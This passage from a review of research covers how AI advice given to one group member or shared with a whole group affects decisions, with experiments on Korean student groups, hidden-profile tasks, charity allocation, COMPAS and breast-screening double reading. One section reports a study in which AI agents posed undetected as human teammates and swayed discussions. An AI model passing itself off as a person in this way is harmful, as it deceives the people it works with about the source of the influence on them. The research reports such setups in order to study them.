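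In the first form of help, the AI posted a counterargument about every eight messages, usually as a question about the option that most members preferred. Everyone saw it, so the advice was shared, although it happened to favor the junior's side. In the second form, the junior could also write to the AI privately. The AI reworded the message and posted it as its own opinion. When no private message was waiting, it posted its own counterargument, so that the seniors could not tell which posts came from the junior. Only the junior knew that the private channel existed. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) described this design in *Amplifying Minority Voices* before testing it, and expected it to make people with minority opinions feel safer.

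Each group completed one task without AI and one with a single form of help. These are the juniors' average answers on seven-point scales and how much they typed.

| | No AI | AI counterarguments | Counterarguments and relayed messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt safe to disagree | 4.25 | 4.08 | 3.17 |
| Felt marginalized | 3.46 | 2.92 | 4.42 |
| Satisfied with the process | 3.79 | 4.92 | 2.92 |
| Characters typed | 578 | 535 | 709 |

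Counterarguments made the juniors more satisfied but did not significantly change how safe they felt. Relaying the juniors' messages made them feel less safe, more marginalized and less satisfied, the opposite of what the designers had hoped. The seniors' answers barely changed.

The two papers should not count as separate confirmations, because the 12 groups from 2025 appear to be among the 24 from 2026. The juniors' averages in the counterargument groups are the same in both papers. If the groups do overlap, the table makes counterarguments look slightly worse for safety than they were. In those 12 groups, the juniors' average rose from 3.67 without AI to 4.08 with counterarguments, an increase that could be due to chance. The other 12 juniors would have started at about 4.83 and fallen to 3.17 with relayed messages, which is a steep drop but comes from only 12 people playing a role.

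The evidence that relaying increased participation is weaker. Juniors with the relay typed about 130 more characters than juniors without AI, but they sent no more messages, and the difference in typing was not significant after a correction for multiple comparisons. Longer messages are also not necessarily a good sign, because a junior whose point was ignored may type more to make it again.

### Why relayed messages backfired

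The interviews suggest an explanation. The seniors saw that the messages came from an AI and felt free to ignore them. One said, "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it." The junior lost nothing personally when the seniors ignored the AI's own arguments, but a relayed message was the junior's own opinion, and the junior couldn't say so without giving up anonymity.

When the AI only gave counterarguments, the junior heard someone else disagree with the majority, and one junior said they no longer felt like the only person who stood out. A relayed message replaced such a counterargument, so the junior lost that support and heard only their own point reworded. Juniors using the relay also had to follow two conversations at once and wait for the AI's next turn, by which time the discussion might have moved on. One complained that the rewording was too formal.

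Lee and Lee (2026) conclude in *Rethinking AI-Mediated Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* that hiding who made an argument can also deprive that person of credit for it. They add that powerful members may rebut an AI's message to strengthen their own position instead of engaging with the objection behind it. But the results might differ in a workplace where people could lose their jobs for dissenting openly, because anonymity would matter more there. The juniors in this experiment risked missing only a small bonus.

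In Korea, the group received a junior's opinion under an AI's name. On the hospital panel, Ben and Carla instead receive a chatbot's opinion under Anna's name. If people discount what they believe comes from an AI, the junior's opinion gets less weight than it deserves, and the chatbot's may get more than Ben and Carla would give it if they knew its source.

Some other evidence suggests such a discount. In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026), people and AI agents exchanged messages in pairs over 40 rounds, and people were less willing to adopt suggestions from partners they believed to be AI. The difference was smaller in groups with a high proportion of AI agents. In Korea, several participants said they might have paid more attention to the AI's messages if a person had seemed to be writing them.

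However, people don't always discount AI. In the investment experiment by Greubel and colleagues, participants followed a chatbot more readily than a human adviser. Those participants were alone and had asked for help with an unfamiliar choice, whereas the Korean seniors already had a preference and two colleagues who shared it. The seniors also knew that the AI's job was to object, and some noticed that its position shifted with the discussion. Ben may be more receptive than they were if he has no firm view about the surgeon. A direct test would give every group the same argument, attributed to a colleague in some groups and to a chatbot in others. Lee and colleagues recommend an experiment of this kind.

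### Private help with wording

An AI can also help one person be more persuasive or likable without offering any opinion on the case. Argyle, Bail and colleagues tested something close to this in October 2022, before ChatGPT was released (*Leveraging AI for democratic discourse*, 2023). They paired people who disagreed about gun regulation in the United States to chat online. In some pairs, GPT-3, an early language model, privately suggested ways for one person to reword their messages. Each suggestion restated the partner's point, acknowledged that the partner's view was legitimate or made the message more polite. The person could accept a suggestion, edit it or send the original, and the partner saw only the message sent.

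The experiment involved 1,574 people, and those with the assistant accepted about two thirds of its suggestions. In conversations long enough for at least one suggestion, the partners of people with the assistant rated the conversation about 4 percentage points higher than people in chats without an assistant did. They were also slightly more willing to respect political opponents and let them make their case, by about 2.5 points on average and about 6 points when the conversation was long enough for four suggestions. The people using the assistant also became more willing to do this, but they did not rate the conversation higher.

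Participants' views on gun regulation moved no further in the chats with AI than in the chats without it. The researchers had designed the assistant not to change the content of the messages, and in their text analysis they found that it changed the tone but not the topic. When they contacted participants again almost three months later, they found no sign that the effects had lasted.

Of these experiments, this one is the closest to Anna's situation in one way, because the partner saw only the finished message. It shows that private help can change how the other person experiences a conversation without giving the helped person any new facts. If a chatbot helped Anna acknowledge Ben's concerns before answering them, he might enjoy the hearing more and listen to her longer. But the partners in this experiment were strangers who did not have to agree on anything, and the attitude results give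 no reason to think that polite wording alone would win Ben's vote.

### Influence and disagreement

None of these experiments measured an influence share in the sense used for the hospital panel. That would require each member's independent first judgment and the group's final one, in comparable form. The Shanghai pairs produced only a joint text, and nobody knows what either partner would have written alone. Even if most of the final wording came from Kimi, the partner without it might have chosen the angle and rejected the weak drafts.

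The Korean experiment comes closer, because the researchers gave the members opposing preferences from the start. The groups' final decisions matched the seniors' preferences about 80 percent of the time, and Lee and Lee conclude that neither form of help was enough to change this. Lone juniors therefore did not clearly win more decisions with an AI's support, which fits the older finding that initial majorities usually prevail. With the relay, juniors rated their influence at only 2.42 out of 7.

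But the groups made only 12 decisions with each form of help. If counterarguments had reduced the seniors' success rate from 80 percent to 60, we would expect them to succeed in about seven of the 12 decisions instead of about ten, a difference that could easily be chance. The experiment can rule out a dramatic shift of power to the junior, but not a moderate one. We also can't infer from it what happens when a chair or a respected senior doctor consults a chatbot, since that person would already have the standing the juniors lacked.

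Among the Tsinghua teams in which every member had ChatGPT, results tended to be better when one person or a few did most of the work with it. Groups may benefit from letting their most skilled user take charge of the AI. Another possible explanation is that well-organized teams divide up their work and would have done better anyway. Either way, this arrangement gives those users more control over what the rest of the team sees. If only one member asks the chatbot about the surgeon and the question is misleading, the team won't have an answer to a better question.

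The Shanghai results on disagreement partly match the earlier arithmetic, in which the panel's estimates moved closer together if all three members consulted the chatbot and further apart if only Anna did. The Shanghai partners sounded most alike when both had Kimi. Pairs in which only one partner had Kimi scored slightly higher on the difference measure than pairs without it, but this difference could be due to chance. The measure compares what people said while writing, not their verdicts on a case, and two people can describe a surgeon's record in very different words and still vote the same way.

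The extra disagreement in pairs where only one member had Kimi would help a panel if it led Ben to ask how the chatbot had counted the emergency operations. It would help less if he objected only because he resented Anna's advantage, or if he gave in as soon as she offered another fluent answer. The coding of the Shanghai conversations does not distinguish between these possibilities.

### The missing test of accuracy

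As of December 2026, no published experiment seems to have given AI to exactly one member of a group judging a case with a correct answer. Some negotiation experiments have a similar design. *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* (2026) describes earlier work in which an AI advised or coached one side. But negotiators want different things, and a good result for one may be bad for the other, so these experiments don't show whether private advice helps a group reach the correct answer.

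The closest experiment using a task with a correct answer gave private AI help to every member. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026), groups of three chose among job candidates in a hidden-profile task. In one condition, each member received private messages from an AI that summarized the discussion, encouraged quiet people to speak and argued for neglected candidates. The AI was not given the candidates' qualities or told which of them was best. All three members chose the best candidate in 26 of 46 groups with private AI help, 26 of 46 with a facilitator that addressed the whole group, and 15 of 46 without AI.

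So private messages can improve a group's decision, at least when everyone receives them and they concern the discussion rather than the answer. After adjusting for how much each group talked, the researchers found that members with private AI repeated shared facts about half as often as members without it. They did not reveal significantly more of the facts that only they knew (an average of 1.9 about the best candidate, compared with 1.7 without AI). Some of the improvement may have come from greater agreement, because a group counted as correct only if its vote was unanimous, and groups with AI were much more likely to vote unanimously. The benefit might have been smaller under majority rule, where two correct votes would have been enough.

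Anna's chatbot is different because it gives an opinion on the case, and only she receives it. To find out what such advice does, researchers would need to record every member's first judgment, then compare panels without AI, panels where one member has it secretly, and panels where the others know about it. The AI would also have to be wrong in some cases. If it were always right, groups that deferred to the advised member would have an advantage, and researchers couldn't learn whether the other two members could catch a mistake.

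In the earlier jury example, good advice to one member raised the panel's accuracy from about 65 percent to 79 percent if the other two voted on their own judgment, and to 90 percent if they always followed the advised member. Researchers could therefore use a panel's accuracy to measure how much its members deferred, even if the members did not realize they were deferring.

Such an experiment would need about 150 panels in each condition to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the rise from 65 to 79 percent, if each panel judged a single case. That is more than three times as many per condition as Córdova and colleagues used, but having each panel judge several cases would reduce the number needed.

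## Experiments in which the whole group shares the AI

Several of the problems with Anna's advice seem to arise because Ben and Carla can't see it. A hospital could avoid this by giving the panel one AI system whose messages everyone reads. Researchers have tried shared AI systems with hundreds of groups. Any problem that persists when everyone can see the AI's messages can't be due to secrecy alone. In some experiments the AI only facilitates the discussion, and in others it supplies facts or recommends an answer.

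### Bringing out more facts

A shared AI can get group members to say what they know. Alsobay and colleagues gave 281 groups of five a hidden-profile task. Each group had ten minutes in a text chat to choose one of three invented cities for a sporting event. The best city scored 6 and the runner-up 2, counting plus one for each good fact and minus one for each bad fact, but every member's own fact sheet made the runner-up look best. Some groups had no help, some saw one reminder to share information, and others had a facilitator, either a sixth participant or GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. The facilitators had no information about the cities.

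Groups with the AI facilitator mentioned about three more of the 30 facts than groups without help. All five members contributed something new in 61 percent of the AI groups and in 39 percent of the groups without help. The AI addressed a particular member in 68 percent of its messages, while human facilitators did so in 25 percent of theirs. Some participants found this useful, and others felt singled out.

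Yet only 23 percent of the AI groups chose the best city, compared with 31 percent of the unaided groups. The gap could be due to chance, but a rough calculation suggests that any improvement from the AI was at most about six percentage points.

The groups went wrong mainly after they had shared the facts. If they had added up the good and bad facts they mentioned, 63 percent of the AI groups and 60 percent of the unaided ones would have chosen the best city. Many groups had therefore typed out enough evidence to identify the best city but chose another. This calculation assumes that all facts carry equal weight, though a group might reasonably care more about transport than humidity. Facts about the runner-up, which everyone had favored at the start, were also more strongly associated with the final choice than facts about the best city. Earlier hidden-profile experiments found the same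 attachment to first preferences.

The AI facilitators that Córdova and colleagues tested did help groups choose the best job candidate, but the task was easier in two ways. Participants knew that the best candidate was the one with the most "exceptional" ratings, so once the ratings were in the chat they only had to count. Their fact sheets also pointed to different candidates, so no group started out agreeing on the wrong one. The AI was also a newer model, GPT-5, and it challenged early agreement. We can't tell from the two experiments which of these differences mattered. But a hospital panel has no scoring rule, and one misleading file could give all three members the same wrong first impression, so its position is more like that of the groups choosing a city.

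In the experiment by Córdova and colleagues, groups did equally well whether the facilitator wrote to everyone or to each member privately, but with so few groups, the true difference could be as large as 20 points in either direction. Groups with the shared facilitator revealed an average of 2.3 facts about the best candidate that only one member had known, significantly more than groups without AI. Private messages had no clear effect on the number of these facts that groups revealed.

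Participants preferred the shared version, rating it higher on all eight questions about the facilitator, seven of them significantly. One person who received private messages complained that the AI "had different responses for every group member." So people can dislike private advice even when everyone gets some and it is no less useful than shared advice.

### Facts that nobody can check

*How Can Teams Benefit From AI Team Members?* (Zercher, Jussupow and colleagues, 2025) tested a chatbot that had facts about the case and so, unlike a facilitator that has no information about it, could mislead the group about them. In the study, 215 students in Germany met face to face in 81 teams to choose the best of four applicants for a pilot's job. Some teams had the chatbot, called Alex and based on the older model GPT-3.5, on a laptop that all members could see.

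In one version, Alex had every fact that the three human members held between them. In the other, Alex replaced the third member and had only that person's fact sheet. Nobody told the teams how many of the facts Alex had.

| | Three people, no AI | Three people and a fully informed AI | Two people and a partly informed AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams | 25 | 28 | 28 |
| Chose the best applicant | 28% | 68% | 29% |
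| Followed the AI's recommendation | – | 79% | 41% |
| Average trust in the AI, from 1 to 5 | – | 3.47 | 3.21 |

Guessing would have been right 25 percent of the time, so only the fully informed AI clearly helped. It recommended the right applicant, so a team could succeed just by following it. The partly informed AI recommended a wrong applicant because its fact sheet was as misleading as everyone else's. Teams were right to doubt its recommendation, but they failed to combine its facts with their own.

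They discussed the facts held only by Alex more than twice as much as teams in the other conditions did. But all eight teams that chose correctly included someone who had preferred the best applicant before the discussion began, so Alex's facts apparently never led a team to the right choice when both people had started out wrong.

Zercher and colleagues attribute this to social validation, people's tendency to trust a fact more when somebody else confirms it. Every fact the fully informed Alex mentioned was also on at least one teammate's sheet, so that person could confirm it. Nobody could confirm the facts that only the partly informed Alex had, and teams with that version questioned its answers more often.

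*AI as a Team Member* (2026), the University of Mannheim's summary of the research, draws the stronger conclusion that people trust information from an AI only if they can check it against their own knowledge. The experiment doesn't establish this, because the two versions of Alex also differed in whether they recommended the right applicant and in the size of the teams they worked with. Average trust in the two versions differed by only a quarter of a point. A better test would keep the recommendation and team size the same and vary only whether a human teammate also had the AI's facts.

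Still, the result suggests a limit to how much openness can help the hospital panel. Suppose Anna reports a published complication rate and shows Ben and Carla the chatbot's answer. Much like the students who worked with the partly informed Alex, they can read what the AI wrote but have no other source for the information. They may disregard a correct figure because they can't confirm it. They would need the study the figure came from to judge it properly, and the surgeon's record to find out whether the chatbot had miscounted the emergency operations.

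Teams often followed the fully informed AI, but it was always right about the best applicant. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether people who could confirm most of the AI's facts would have noticed a mistake in its conclusion.

### Influence that agreement hides

Many group decisions have no correct answer, so it is harder to tell whether an AI has changed them for better or worse. Researchers often measure how closely members agree, but a group can agree just as closely as before on a different decision.

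*Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026) reports two studies by researchers at Google DeepMind. In total, 879 people discussed in groups of three how to divide real donations among charities. In the larger study, each of 225 groups had three five-minute discussions, each about a different set of three charities. One discussion had no AI. In another, an AI summarized what members had said. In the third, an AI looked for problems, such as agreement without reasons, and asked questions about them. The researchers instructed both AIs not to introduce their own ideas.

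Neither AI significantly changed how closely the members agreed, perhaps because most groups nearly agreed anyway. But the average share given to one charity, the Global Fund for Women, was lower than without an AI, by 5.5 percentage points with the AI that asked questions and 3.8 points with the one that summarized. The agreement score could not show this drop because it compares members only with each other. Three members who all give a charity 29.5 percent agree just as perfectly as if they had all given it 35.

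The researchers had not planned this analysis, and looking at nine charities and two AIs gave them 18 chances to find a difference. However, the probability of the largest gap arising by chance in a single comparison was below 0.001, so chance would produce a gap that large in fewer than 2 percent of searches through 18 comparisons.

The cause of the shift is less clear. Parisi and colleagues concluded from the transcripts that the AIs often restated the splits members proposed, so an unusual proposal could become a reference point for everyone. But they noticed this most with the AI that summarized, and the shift was larger with the AI that asked people for reasons. Being asked for reasons may have changed people's minds in ways that had little to do with repetition.

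Participants preferred having an AI in the discussion. The paper describes this as greater trust in the process, but the survey had no question about trust. Participants' average rating for feeling heard was 4.4 out of 5 with either AI and 4.5 without one. Many who preferred an AI praised it for including everyone, yet some members dominated the conversation as much as before. So a hospital that asked its panels whether they liked their AI facilitator would learn little about whether it had affected their decisions.

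An AI that recommends an answer can influence a group more directly. In *Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?* (Chiang, Lu and colleagues, 2023), 326 people, working alone or in groups, predicted whether criminal defendants would reoffend within two years. Everyone saw the prediction made by COMPAS, a commercial risk-scoring program that many US states have used. Groups followed COMPAS more often than individuals did, both when it was right and when it was wrong, and they were not significantly more accurate.

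In the chat logs, members based their first opinions on the program's prediction and used it as a tiebreaker when they disagreed, which may explain its extra influence. Some of that extra influence could also come from the way groups combine opinions. If each of three people independently sides with the program 70 percent of the time, their majority will side with it 78 percent of the time, even though nobody trusts it more than before.

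This matches the Edinburgh experiment, where the advice was also open to the whole group and large committees never overruled the expert. Groups whose members had more varied styles of thinking relied on COMPAS less but were no more accurate. Consulting several AIs might not help either. When Tsuchiya and Baba gave individuals several AI advisers, disagreement among the advisers could make people less willing to follow the majority without making their decisions more accurate.

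### An AI that passes for a colleague

The participants in these experiments knew that an AI was involved, but Yan, Han and colleagues (2025) hid this from theirs in *The Social Blindspot in Human–AI Collaboration*. They put 905 people into three-person online groups, and in many of the groups one or two members were AI agents posing as people. Some agents were supportive and tried to build agreement, while others were contrarian and challenged what people said.

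Participants could barely tell AI teammates from human ones. At the end, they labeled 31 percent of the AI teammates and 28 percent of the human ones as AI.

The agents changed the discussions anyway. In groups of two people and one contrarian AI, people felt less safe speaking up than in all-human groups, by about two thirds of a standard deviation, and independent raters thought the discussions were worse. With a supportive AI, raters thought the discussions were better, and people felt about as safe as in all-human groups.

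But better discussions did not always lead to better answers. In one task, participants ranked items by how useful they would be after a plane crash in the cold, first alone and then again after discussing them, and their answers were compared with an expert ranking. Those who had argued with one contrarian AI improved more than those in all-human groups, although the contrarian AI tended to make discussions less pleasant. Its objections may have made people think harder, or the AI may have supplied correct answers, since the task is a version of a classic exercise that was probably in its training data. People who worked with two supportive AIs also improved more than the all-human groups, which fits the second explanation. On the other two tasks, an ethical dilemma and a movie plot, AI teammates had no clear effect on people's individual work.

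In the Korean experiment, by contrast, senior group members dismissed objections that they knew came from an AI. The two experiments used different tasks and different AIs, so comparing them doesn't establish that an AI has more influence when people take it for a person. Yan and colleagues told no group about the AI before or during the discussion, so their results can't show how much difference the concealment made.

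If Anna repeated the chatbot's arguments as her own, Ben and Carla would also be responding to an AI while believing they were responding to a person. But Anna can drop a weak argument before the hearing, and Ben and Carla can ask her what she thinks.

### Which problems come from privacy

Everyone in these groups could see the AI. The groups still followed a recommendation too readily, changed their decisions without agreeing more closely than before, and failed to use facts they had in front of them. These problems therefore don't depend on the advice being private. Some don't depend on AI either, since people also follow human experts too closely and neglect facts when no AI is involved. A hospital that gave all three panel members the same chatbot should expect the same problems.

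Other problems depend on Ben and Carla not knowing about the chatbot. They can't adjust for its influence on Anna or recognize when two colleagues are repeating the same source, and they may credit her with knowledge she doesn't have. The evidence for these problems comes from formal models and experiments on human groups, because the experiments on shared AI did not vary whether colleagues knew about one member's adviser.

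Anna's situation also combines secrecy with unequal access. If she told Ben and Carla about the chatbot, she would end the secrecy but would still be the only one who could ask it another question. Giving everyone the chatbot would end both, but the panel would no longer have two members whose judgment the chatbot had not influenced. In the Shanghai experiment, partners who both had a chatbot sounded more alike than partners who had one between them.

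A simple calculation shows what the panel gains and loses by sharing the chatbot. Suppose each member is right 60 percent of the time without it, anyone who reads its answer adopts that answer 40 percent of the time, and the members vote without discussing the case.

| | Only Anna reads the answer | All three read the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Panel's accuracy when the chatbot is right | 72% | 85% |
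| Panel's accuracy when the chatbot is wrong | 53% | 30% |

With these numbers, sharing makes the panel more accurate on average only if the chatbot is right more than about 65 percent of the time. Even then, sharing makes the panel much less likely to decide correctly when the chatbot is wrong. Discussion might raise the 30 percent, since three people who have read the same answer can look for its mistakes together. But the experiment with Alex suggests they would also need something to check the answer against.

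## Breast screening: when one of two readers sees the AI

Breast screening is the closest thing in everyday use to Anna's panel. In many countries two specialists read every mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, and settle doubtful cases together. In Germany, researchers have followed hundreds of thousands of cases in which neither, one or both of the readers used an AI system. When a group calls a woman back, further tests show whether she has cancer, so at least some of the group's decisions can be checked.

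### Two readers and a conference

In the German program, two radiologists read each woman's images separately. If neither finds anything suspicious, she needs no further tests. If either does, the case goes to a consensus conference, which includes both readers and a head radiologist. The conference decides whether to recall the woman for tests such as an ultrasound. One reader can therefore force a discussion but not a recall, and so has less power than a member of a group where a single vote decides.

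*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) describes the introduction of an AI system called Vara MG at 12 screening sites. The study, PRAIM, analyzed 461,818 women and 119 radiologists. For each case, each radiologist chose either an ordinary image viewer or one with AI. A radiologist who chose the ordinary viewer did not see the AI's output, even if the other reader did. Only one reader used the AI viewer for 152,970 women, and both used it for 107,769. Neither used it for the other 201,079 women, who formed the control group.

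The AI viewer tagged more than half of all cases as normal in the radiologist's worklist. It also had a "safety net" for the 1.5 percent of cases that the software rated most suspicious. If a radiologist judged one of these normal, the viewer showed an alert that marked the suspicious area, with a prompt to reconsider. The radiologist therefore saw the normal tag before judging a case, but saw the alert only after making an independent first judgment.

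After statistical adjustment, radiologists detected 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.7 in the control group. They recalled 37.4 women per 1,000 in the AI group and 38.3 in the control group, a difference that could be due to chance, and about 11 percent of cases in each group went to a conference. More than half of the increase in detected cancers came from ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form confined to the milk ducts, and some of these cancers might never have become dangerous.

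### From one reader's alert to a recall

The group dropped about half of the suspicions that a reader had adopted from the AI. Radiologists saw the safety net's alert in 2,233 cases and changed their assessment in 1,077 of them (48 percent). Those 1,077 cases led to 541 recalls, and 204 of the recalled women had cancer.

After an accepted alert, 50 percent of conferences ended in a recall, compared with 36 percent in the AI group as a whole, so the conferences do not seem to have been especially skeptical of these alerts. Of the women recalled after an accepted alert, 38 percent had cancer, compared with 14 percent of all recalled women in the AI group, which suggests that the conferences were right to recall them more often. Eisemann and colleagues do not report whether the conferences knew that an alert had prompted the suspicion. Either way, the conferences had more than the AI's opinion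 to consider, because a radiologist had already looked at the images again and agreed with it.

The conferences had no such control over the 1,156 alerts that radiologists rejected. If the other reader was using the ordinary viewer and saw nothing wrong, the case ended there, and that reader never learned about the alert. So although a group can reject a member's mistaken suspicions, it can't recover a correct one that the member has privately dismissed. Rejecting the alerts will have spared some healthy women a recall, but it may also have missed some cancers. The researchers planned to look into this after two to three years of follow-up.

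According to the paper, radiologists would have missed the 204 cancers without the alerts. This seems clear in one example, where both readers had judged the images normal and changed their minds after seeing the alert. But when only one reader had the AI viewer, the other may have noticed the same cancer unaided, which would have sent the case to a conference anyway. The group might therefore have missed fewer than 204 cancers without the alerts.

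The normal tag could instead make a reader less suspicious. With the AI viewer, radiologists spent an average of 39 seconds on tagged cases and 67 seconds on the rest. They still sent 8,032 tagged cases to a conference, which led to 1,905 recalls and 20 detected cancers. The detection rate was 0.13 cancers per 1,000 tagged cases, compared with 0.23 in the control group. The tag may have made some readers less watchful, but the two groups together had only 45 such cancers, so chance or differences between the radiologists could also explain the gap.

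### Easy cases and pooled readers

PRAIM did not assign cases to the AI viewer at random. Some radiologists used it for the cases tagged normal and switched to the ordinary viewer for the rest, so the AI group contained more easy cases. One reason for switching was that everyone's markings are easier to display at the conference if all the readers have used the same software. A reader who expected a discussion therefore had a reason to use the same viewer as colleagues without AI. Another reason was that the AI viewer lacked a useful zoom function for part of the study.

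The researchers corrected for this by giving the most weight to cases that were about equally likely to be in either group, based on who read them and whether the AI had tagged them normal. The correction makes a large difference. Without it, the detection rates were 6.4 and 6.0 per 1,000, and the AI group had clearly more recalls, at 44.5 per 1,000 compared with 38.4. The bias probably made the AI look worse at finding cancer, because more of the suspicious cases went to the control group. A test that replaced the AI with a placebo showed no sign of remaining bias, but it was too imprecise to rule out a gap of about 10 percent in either direction.

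Switching viewers also means that the control group was not entirely free of AI. A radiologist who noticed that a case had no normal tag, and then opened it in the ordinary viewer, already knew that the software had not cleared it. Vara, which makes the software, funded the study by Eisemann and colleagues, took part in its design and writing, and employs three of its authors.

The main result combines cases where one reader used the AI with cases where both did, which is its most important limitation as evidence on private advice. The paper's additional tables give results by equipment manufacturer and from other statistical methods, but not separately for one-reader and two-reader use. The anonymized data are public, so other researchers may be able to attempt that separation.

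Showing the AI's output to both readers instead of one could do more good when the AI is right and more harm when it is wrong. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose both readers have missed a cancer, and each would accept a correct alert half the time, independently of the other. An alert to one reader would catch half of these cancers, and alerts to both would catch three quarters. Now suppose the AI has wrongly tagged a cancer as normal, and the tag lowers a reader's chance of noticing it from 80 percent to 60. Both readers would miss it 4 percent of the time if neither saw the tag, 8 percent if one did and 16 percent if both did. PRAIM's combined result can't show whether the benefit or the harm was larger.

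### When the AI is a reader itself

In PRAIM, an alert could start a conference only if a radiologist accepted it. In ScreenTrustCAD, a trial at a Stockholm hospital, the AI could send cases to conference directly. Two radiologists and an AI system from the company Lunit each read the mammograms of 55,581 women without seeing the others' readings (Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, 2023, *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden*). If any of the three flagged a case, two radiologists discussed it. They could see the AI's score and markings, so its advice was shared at this stage.

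The AI and both radiologists read almost every case, so the researchers could compare different combinations of readers on the same women. Cases flagged by the AI or the first radiologist included 261 cancers, compared with 250 for the two radiologists. The AI and the first radiologist flagged 21 percent more cases than the two radiologists, but their flags led to 4 percent fewer recalls. Most of the cases that only the AI had flagged were rejected in the discussions.

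*Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial*, a later analysis by Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, breaks the decisions down by who flagged the case. The last column, calculated from its figures, is the number of cancers divided by the number of all cases discussed.

| Flagged by | Cases discussed | Recalled | Cancer among those recalled | Cancers per 100 cases discussed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
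| AI only | 1,886 | 4.6% | 22% | 1.0 |
| One radiologist only | 1,858 | 14.2% | 3.4% | 0.5 |
| AI and one radiologist | 632 | 38.6% | 25.0% | 9.7 |
| Two radiologists, not the AI | 629 | 57.2% | 2.5% | 1.4 |
| All three | 484 | 82.6% | 34.2% | 28.3 |

In each of the first two rows, one reader was suspicious and two were not, but the discussions led to a recall three times as often when the suspicious reader was a radiologist as when it was the AI. The radiologists recalled only 86 of the 1,886 women flagged by the AI alone. The high share of cancers among those recalls doesn't prove that recalling so few was a mistake, because the radiologists may have picked the most worrying cases. The last column is more informative, though it counts only cancers found after a recall. Despite fewer recalls, about twice as many cancers were found per case when only the AI was suspicious as when only one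 radiologist was.

In the two rows where exactly two readers flagged a case, the discussions recalled more women when both readers were radiologists, but cases flagged by the AI and one radiologist were about seven times as likely to lead to a cancer diagnosis. Correlated errors may explain this, since two radiologists with similar training can find the same harmless features suspicious.

Dembrower and colleagues suggest that participants in the discussions tended to reject AI-only flags because they knew that two colleagues had already seen nothing wrong. If so, they may have been trusting those colleagues rather than distrusting the AI. Half of the accepted alerts in PRAIM ended in a recall, but this does not show that an AI's suspicion is more likely to lead to a recall merely because a radiologist adopts it. PRAIM's alerts covered only the most suspicious 1.5 percent of cases, whereas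 the Stockholm system flagged 5.7 percent, and a radiologist's second look adds evidence of its own.

### What the group throws away

Conferences at a German screening unit were more willing to follow the AI. In *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues (2026) added an AI reader to the screening of 15,356 women. The conferences discussed 861 additional cases that only the AI had flagged, which led to 149 recalls and the detection of 10 cancers. The recall rate of 17 percent was almost four times Stockholm's, but only 7 percent of the recalled women had cancer. This amounted to 1.2 cancers per 100 AI-only flags, barely more than in Stockholm. The software and the women were different, but the comparison suggests that Stockholm's strict discussions may have missed fewer detectable cancers than their low recall rate implies.

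To find out what a group has missed, researchers have to follow the women it did not recall. Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, could do this because they used old mammograms from 45,602 British women, with more than three years of follow-up. They combined the original first reader's decision with that of a Google AI system, then had pairs of readers settle the cases that needed a joint decision. (Google employees were among the authors, and the decisions did not affect any patient's care.)

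The pairs were very good at removing false alarms, clearing roughly 3,900 women without cancer whom the AI or the first reader had flagged. But they also overruled 93 correct flags from the AI. Most of these women's cancers were found only later, through symptoms or at the next screening. Before the joint decisions, the AI and the first reader had flagged 32 percent of the cancers that would appear between screenings. Afterward, only 9 percent were still marked for recall, compared with 6 percent when both original readers were human.

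However, in 36 of the 84 overruled cases where the researchers knew the cancer's location, the AI had marked the wrong place. A pair that looked there and found healthy tissue had good reason to dismiss the warning. In another 24 cases, the AI had marked only the cancer, and the pair still rejected the warning.

### Knowing that the first reader was an AI

Unlike these studies, *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026) varied whether the second person knew that an AI was involved. Four radiologists reviewed mammograms from 220 women after a first reading by either an AI or another radiologist. The first reader's markings looked the same in both cases, and the researchers randomly decided whether to reveal who had made them.

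When the AI had done the first reading, the radiologists corrected a mistake in 13.6 percent of readings if they did not know the reading's source and in 19.1 percent if they did. They were also better at overturning wrong readings from the AI than equally wrong ones from a person. This is some of the most direct evidence that telling a colleague a reading came from AI helps them catch its errors. Most of the benefit came from removing false alarms. The radiologists also dismissed 13 correct flags from the AI, about equally often whether or not they knew the source.

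The check would probably be weaker on the hospital panel than in the experiment. The radiologists had read a summary of the AI's accuracy and common mistakes, and more than a third of the women had cancer, which may have made the radiologists unusually alert. They also saw the AI's markings, whereas Ben would hear only Anna's opinion.

### Fewer second readers

The strongest evidence that AI can improve screening as a whole comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned almost 106,000 women to screening with or without AI. The software assigned each case to one or two radiologists and marked suspicious areas for them. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final result. The AI group had 1.55 cancers per 1,000 women diagnosed between screenings or within two years of the last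 one, and the other group had 1.76. The difference could be due to chance, but the result shows that AI-supported screening was not substantially worse by this measure. Screening detected 80.5 percent of cancers with AI and 73.8 percent without, and it correctly cleared 98.5 percent of women without cancer in both groups.

Counting the cancers that appear later matters because a program can raise its detection rate by finding more cancers that are harmless. MASAI therefore answers a question that PRAIM left open, though it used a different AI system in a different way. It does not show what happens when only one of two readers has AI.

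It also points toward screening with fewer human readers. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that the trial reduced radiologists' reading work by 44 percent, and that many Swedish regions have begun to introduce AI-supported screening. That reduction implies that nearly nine in ten women had only one radiologist read their images. The only other assessment of those images came from the AI, and the radiologist could see it.

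## Peer review: when one reviewer uses AI

In academic peer review, as in breast screening, several specialists judge the same case before somebody combines their opinions. The largest machine-learning conferences are good places to study peer review because they publish many of their reviews and sometimes run experiments on their own reviewers. (In computer science, a paper at a leading conference counts for about as much as a journal article.) A biopsy can check a screening decision, but no comparable test shows whether a conference was right to accept a paper, so researchers can measure how AI changes the decisions more easily than whether it improves them.

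### From several reviews to one decision

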